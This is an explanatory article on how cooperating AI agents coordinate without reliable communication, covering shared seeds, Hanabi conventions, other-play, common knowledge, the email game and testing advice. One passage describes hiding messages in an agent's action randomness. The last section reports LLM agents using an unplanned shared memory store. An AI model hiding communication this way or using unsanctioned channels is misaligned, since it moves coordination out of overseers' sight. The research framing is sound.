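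The agents also need a way to agree on *s*. In *PeerSwap* (2024), a protocol for peer-to-peer networks, each pair of neighbours exchanges random numbers at start-up and uses the sum as a common seed. *Randomness compression in communication networks* (2026) proves that agents who must always match also need a seed with at least as many possible values as there are outcomes to match on.

The index is the weak point. Take the two agents that must choose the same server while using each server half the time. They use the draw for step *n* at step *n*, until agent 2 fails to advance its counter after step 3:

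| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's server | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2's server | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

From step 4 on, agent 2 is one draw behind. Different draws are unrelated, so in the long run the agents match half the time, as they would with private coins. A restart that sets the counter back to zero has the same effect, and the agents never realign. If the agents instead alternate between the servers in a fixed order, they do even worse, because agents that are one step apart never match.

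A clock is a safer index than a counter because an agent can read the time again after a restart. Errors occur when the agents' clocks disagree. If the clocks are 5 milliseconds apart and the index changes every 100 milliseconds, the agents use different draws 5% of the time and choose different servers 2.5% of the time. Changing the index less often reduces these errors but gives an opponent more time to exploit a choice it has seen.

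One-time password tokens have the same problem. The token and the server share a secret, and each keeps its own copy of a counter. NetIQ's *Resynchronization of the Counter* explains that the copies drift apart because the token's advances whenever the user requests a password, while the server's advances only after a successful login. The server therefore also tests the password against the next few counter values, and if one matches, it moves its own counter to that value.

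Agents that can see each other's choices can copy this repair. With two servers, a wrong guess about the partner's index fits ten observed choices with probability 1/1,024, so ten observations are usually enough to pick the right index out of eight candidates. Only one agent should make the correction, because if two agents are one step apart and each jumps to the other's index, they are still one step apart. An occasional message that states the index is simpler. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2020) quotes an optional version of the password standard that takes this approach. The server compares the token's counter with its own and adopts the token's value if the password is valid and the gap is small enough.

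### Same seed, slightly different policies

Two agents that share a seed and an index can still choose different actions if a designer has updated one agent's policy. Suppose a shared draw between 0 and 1 selects one of ten actions. The old policy gives each action probability 0.1, so the first action covers draws from 0 to 0.1, the second from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. The new policy moves 0.05 of probability from the first action to the last. This shifts all nine boundaries by 0.05, so the agents choose different actions 45% of the time, although the update moved only 5% of the probability.

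A method due to Thomas Holenstein does much better. The seed produces a list of random pairs, each made of an action and a height between 0 and 1. Each agent goes down the list and takes the first action whose height is below the probability its own policy gives that action. If δ is the amount of probability that separates the two policies, the agents disagree with probability at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}$$

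For δ = 0.05, the bound on disagreement is 9.5%. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) proves that no method that uses only a shared seed can guarantee a lower rate for every pair of policies. If the agents can exchange messages, they can make the disagreement as small as they like, according to the survey *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019).

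### Assigning roles

A role can be as simple as a number in a configuration file, and it removes the limits on identical copies. It fails when two agents hold the same number or when a number the plan requires is missing. In the channel example, the team earns 1/2 if transmitter 1 always sends its packets and transmitter 2 stays silent. If a technician replaces transmitter 1 with a unit configured as number 2, neither unit sends and the team earns 0. If both units are configured as number 1, they collide when both have packets but succeed when only one does, so the team still earns 1/2. A transmitter that has lost its number should therefore send. Designers can work out such a default in advance for any plan with few roles.

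### Joint training as talk before the game

Agents that train together settle many such questions without anyone writing down the answers. Training serves the same purpose as a discussion before the game, and the policies store the resulting conventions. A second team trained separately on the same task may learn different conventions.

The card game Hanabi shows how much coordination can depend on conventions. Two to five players try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the others' hands but not its own. On its turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a limited number of hints to point out all cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game, and the best possible score is 25. Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. For example, "this card is green"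 may also mean "play it now".

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve two-player teams with a leading method of the time. The teams averaged 23.97 points, but when the researchers paired players from different teams, the average fell to 2.52. In one such pair, a player hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

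All the teams had the same task, and every player was competent. The loss came entirely from the teams' conventions, which were equally good but incompatible. Researchers call the problem of avoiding this loss zero-shot coordination. Designers may agree on a training method but not on the resulting policies, and they want their agents to work together the first time they meet. Researchers call scores within a team self-play and scores between teams cross-play.

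### Other-play and off-belief learning

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A team that trains together settles on one of the nine and earns 1. Two players from different teams, each pulling their own team's lever, would match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one both can identify without a label, so strangers should choose it.

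To find such policies, other-play randomly relabels the game for each agent in each training episode, in ways that leave the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, these relabellings are the 120 permutations of the colours. An agent then gains nothing from a code in which red means "discard", because its partner may see red as another colour.

The method needs a list of the game's symmetries, although agents in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) discover usable ones themselves. The method also allows conventions that do not depend on labels. For example, some agents still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

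Off-belief learning removes more of them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had produced them, while expecting everyone to follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. With *Q* the expected reward under these two assumptions and *T* a small constant,

$$\pi_1(a \mid h_i) \propto e^{\,Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h_i,\, a)/T}$$

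If $\pi_0$ is random, a hint that a card is green means only that it is green. The agent still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts. Repeating the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$ lets agents again infer some of the motives behind a hint. This inference returns one level at a time, and in the same way in every training run. In theory each level has exactly one solution, so separately trained agents should be fully compatible.

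The guarantee requires that agents move in turn. If two agents choose simultaneously between two options and score 1 for matching, separate training runs can settle on different choices. Designers can restore uniqueness by numbering the agents and training the later one as if the earlier one had chosen at random. But in this game, the unique solution has both agents choosing at random, so they match only half the time. When only labels distinguish the options, agents need to agree on a label as well as a training method.

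### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Both methods closed most of the gap in two-player Hanabi, and a much simpler one has since closed nearly all of it:

| Training method | Year | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard, plus predicting which cards are playable | 2020 | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with other-play | 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 2021 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
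| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 2021 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Independent PPO, low entropy bonus | 2025 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy bonus | 2025 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The last two rows come from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). Independent PPO is an ordinary learning method with no special provision for partners an agent hasn't trained with. An entropy bonus rewards an agent for keeping its choices random during training. After training, the agent takes its most probable action. With four players, increasing the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the score of separately trained agents from 0.31 to as much as 24.30.

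A small game shows why this works. Both agents get 2 if they both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Teams trained together settle on A or B, so players from different teams average 0 when paired. Against a partner that chooses at random, A and B are each worth 1/3 on average and C is worth 1. Agents that stay random enough during training therefore all rank C first. Forkel and colleagues prove that in any Dec-POMDP, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from every starting point, if training follows the exact gradient and stores a separate value for every history.

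The same mechanism rules out good plans that require a reliable partner. In the three-by-three game from the section on training, A earns 8 if both choose it but looks worst against a random partner, so a high bonus would make the team lose the whole 8. Forkel and colleagues found a similar failure in a version of the cat-and-dog game. Alice stops showing Bob the animal when doing so lowers the payoff by 8, because she can't count on him to use what he sees. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents barely learned.

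All these tests pair agents from a single code base that differ mainly in their random starting values, but separate companies would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, imitated this by training other-play agents for Yokai with 22 variants of the learning code. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85 together, and agents from the same variant 4.89, a difference well within the error. The researchers had first discarded the 11 variants whose agents played poorly even within their own team. The result suggests that competent teams that agree to use other-play can safely write their own code for it, at least in Yokai.

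Training both partners by the same method still matters. In the 2021 experiments, other-play agents averaged 22.81 with a partner trained by other-play, but 4.05 with one that had received extra reward for colour hints early in the game. In the 2020 study, people did better with an other-play agent than with a standard one. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the standard one.

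### Updating or replacing one agent

A retrained agent coordinates poorly with its old teammates, even if it has the same code, data and task. Its self-play score doesn't reveal the problem, as the first row of the table shows. A gradual rollout temporarily lowers the average score because it pairs old agents with new ones. If a fraction *f* of a fleet runs the new version and agents meet in random pairs, a share $2f(1-f)$ of the pairs is mixed, which reaches half at the midpoint. With the 2020 figures, the average score would fall from 24 to about 13 at that point and fully recover only when the rollout finished.

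Designers can replace the whole team at once, or train the new agent with frozen copies of its future teammates so that it learns their conventions. If neither is possible, they need a training method that produces the same conventions every time. In each case, the useful test is to score old and new agents playing together, with each version tried in each role.

### Acting jointly on common knowledge

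Conventions specify what to do in a given situation, but agents must also know that they are in the same situation. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) makes this a condition for acting jointly. Suppose agents A and B see each other and know how far the other can see. Each can then work out which objects they both see, and knows that the other can too. Agent C sees A and B from a distance, but they do not see it, so C shares no common knowledge with them.

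The trained policy is a set of controllers, and each agent runs its own copy of those that concern it:

1. A controller for the whole team uses what all the agents commonly know to divide them into pairs.
2. A controller for each pair uses what that pair commonly knows. It either picks a joint action for both or leaves the choice to the individual agents.
3. An agent that has to choose alone uses its whole private history.

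A and B choose the same joint action because they give the same controller the same input. During training, a shared seed keeps their random choices aligned. After training, the controllers always take the most likely option, so they don't need a seed. Unlike the coordinator of Nayyar and colleagues, the method learns from experience and can use information that only some of the agents have in common.

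In a test with two agents, a coin toss selected one of two payoff tables, and each agent saw the result 75% of the time. In some rounds both saw it and knew the other had too, and in the rest each saw or missed it independently. The method matched independent agents when none of the sightings were common knowledge and matched a central controller when all of them were. In between, it beat both independent agents and agents that used only common knowledge. On three StarCraft maps, it learned faster than QMIX and ended with a similar win rate.

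Coordination based on common information can fail when an agent is wrong about which information is common. If agent A wrongly believes that agent B has seen an enemy, A carries out its half of a joint plan alone. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping the signal that told each agent whether its information was common. Performance fell gradually as the error rate rose. At a rate of 10%, independent errors would make two agents disagree about the signal 18% of the time. The number of agents is also a limit, since eleven agents can be divided into pairs in 10,395 ways, but using a random subset of these pairings reduced performance only modestly.

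### When a message is worth its cost

Agents need a message to coordinate on facts that only one of them has seen. In the channel example, one bit from transmitter 1 raises the reward from 1/2 to 3/4, so sending a bit at every step is worthwhile if the penalty per bit is less than 1/4. The team can do better if transmitter 1 signals only when it has a packet, so that silence means it has none. It then signals half the time, and the team gains as long as the penalty per signal is less than 1/2.

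More generally, suppose each transmitter has a packet with probability *p*. Transmitter 1 should signal whichever condition is rarer, which is a waiting packet if *p* is below 1/2 and an empty queue if it is above. In both cases, signaling is worthwhile if the penalty for each signal is less than *p*. When packets are rare, collisions are also rare, so preventing them brings little benefit.

Relying on silence has a price if signals can get lost, because transmitter 2 then takes a lost signal for an empty queue. At even odds, with loss probability ℓ and cost *c* per signal, the team earns

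$$\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{\ell}{4} - \tfrac{c}{2}$$

and should signal only if *c* is below $(1-\ell)/2$.

For language-model agents, the main drawback of communicating is often the time it takes. *Communication to Completion* (2025) simulates teams in which each agent spends a time step either working, sending a message, answering one or joining a meeting. Asking a question therefore uses one of the sender's steps and answering it uses one of the recipient's, and the agents weigh this before deciding whom to ask.

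An agent can send messages through its ordinary actions with almost no loss in task performance when several actions are about equally good. Schroeder de Witt (2021), in *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trains a sender to do its task well while keeping its choices as random as possible, then encodes a message in that randomness. The receiver must know the sender's policy to decode the message from the actions it sees.

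### Learning what to send

If nobody assigns meanings to the messages, agents have to learn them by trial and error. Suppose agent 1 sees a random bit and sends a 0 or a 1, and the team scores 1 if agent 2 then names the bit. Let agent 1's message equal the bit with probability ½ + *u*, and let agent 2 repeat the message with probability ½ + *v*. They succeed with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2uv$$

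At the start, *u* and *v* are both close to zero. Agent 1 has almost no reason to send a meaningful message, because agent 2 ignores it, and agent 2 has almost no reason to listen. If both values are exactly zero, gradient training never changes them. Otherwise chance determines which of two codes the agents learn, and both codes succeed every time. In some runs *u* and *v* both rise to ½, so that a 1 means 1, and in the others both fall to −½, so that a 1 means 0.

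A sender with one code and a receiver with the other have *u* = ½ and *v* = −½, and they succeed with probability 0, whereas guessing would succeed with probability ½. A learned language is a convention, and it fails in the same way as other conventions when a designer replaces one of the agents.

### The electronic mail game

Messages sent over a channel that sometimes fails can give agents knowledge, but never quite common knowledge. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much this difference can matter in a game where two players each choose A or B. The situation is normal with probability 3/4 and special with probability 1/4. Both players get 1 if they both choose A in the normal situation or both choose B in the special one, and 0 if they agree on the wrong action. If they choose differently, the player who chose B gets −2 and the other gets 0.

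Only player 1 sees the situation. If it is special, her computer automatically sends player 2 a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses an action.

If the situation were common knowledge, both players would always get 1. With the messages, they do no better than by always choosing A, which gives them 0.75. Player 1 chooses A in the normal situation, and the rest follows step by step:

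1. Player 2 receives nothing. The situation is almost certainly normal, so he chooses A.
2. Player 1 sent one message and got no confirmation. Either her message was lost (probability 0.01) or the confirmation was (0.99 × 0.01). The first case is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case player 2 chooses A. Choosing B would give her at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 = −0.51, and A gives her 0. She chooses A.
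3. Player 2 received one message, and his confirmation got no reply. By the same calculation, his confirmation was probably the message that got lost. Player 1 is then in the position of step 2 and chooses A, so he does too.

The same argument applies to every later message. On average the computers send 100 messages before one fails. By then both players know that the situation is special, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still choose A.

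### Do small risks matter?

A willingness to accept small risks would not help the players, because the one who must decide faces a much larger risk than the channel's 1% failure rate. She knows that a message has failed, and the chance that it was hers is about one half, however reliable the channel is. A better channel only makes the exchange longer. Player 1 would risk choosing B in step 2 only if the penalty for choosing it alone were below 0.99, which is less than half the actual penalty.

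The objection is much stronger for a team with a common reward. Let a mismatch now give both agents −2, and let them follow a simple rule: player 1 chooses B whenever the situation is special, and player 2 whenever he has received any message. They fail only if the first message gets lost, so the team earns

$$0.75 + 0.25\,(0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 2) = 0.9925$$

Player 1 has no reason to abandon the rule when no confirmation arrives. Choosing B then gives the team −0.51 on average, while choosing A gives it −0.995, because player 2 may have received the message and chosen B. Unlike in Rubinstein's game, player 1 can't protect herself at her partner's expense. The rule beats always choosing A as long as the penalty for a mismatch is less than 99 times the reward for success.

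Adding confirmations does not improve this rule. Sending the first message three times would reduce the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million if the copies are lost independently, but a single outage could block all three.

The original problem returns if the designers require that a mismatch never happen. Player 2 must then choose A when he has heard nothing, player 1 must choose A when she has no confirmation, and so on as before, so the agents can never use B. The problem also returns if the team fails to find the good rule. When both agents always choose A, either one that tries B alone earns −2, so training one agent at a time leaves them at 0.75.

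### What to establish before deployment

Reports from 2026 suggest that language-model agents often assume a convention where none exists. Hayler and colleagues paired models from different makers in the cat-and-dog game, where Alice can secure 5 points by showing Bob the animal. The mixed pairs scored well below 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice used "light on" for the cat, and GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean the dog. Each had called its own reading usual or natural. Models that wrote complete programs for both players had similar trouble, and even two programs from the same model often failed to work together.

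Hayler and colleagues improved coordination with a written rule that told the agents to avoid any code or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good one. The agents then consistently showed Bob the animal. Across nine tasks, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six and GPT-5.2 in five. But the rule also made agents keep to the safe option in tasks where they had time to form a convention as they went.

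A designer whose agents will lack a reliable channel can check for most of these failures in advance:

- Find out which loss the task has. Give the team a common seed, then distinct roles, then pooled observations, and see which of them raises the reward. If only pooled observations help, no convention will close the gap.

- Compare exactly what the agents will read. Models often match options by alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* before *Katze* in German. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) kept the permitted actions and their wording fixed and changed only the description of what the other agents were doing.

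- Test every pairing that can occur, including old versions with new ones and each maker's agents with the others'. In a game where one lever paid slightly more and another carried a big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever. Each would have passed a test with its own copies.

- Choose a fallback for an agent that has lost its role, its index or its partner, and calculate what the team earns when one agent uses it and the others don't. Then restart agents at random during testing to see whether they recover.

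- Look for channels that nobody planned. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents had access to a scratch store that nobody had presented as shared, and they found and used each other's results within 20 steps. They wrote about as often when no other agent could read the store, so they may not have meant to communicate. A team that passes its tests with such a store may fail once each agent has its own. The paper recommends separating the stores where sharing is not intended, and recording who wrote each entry where it is.
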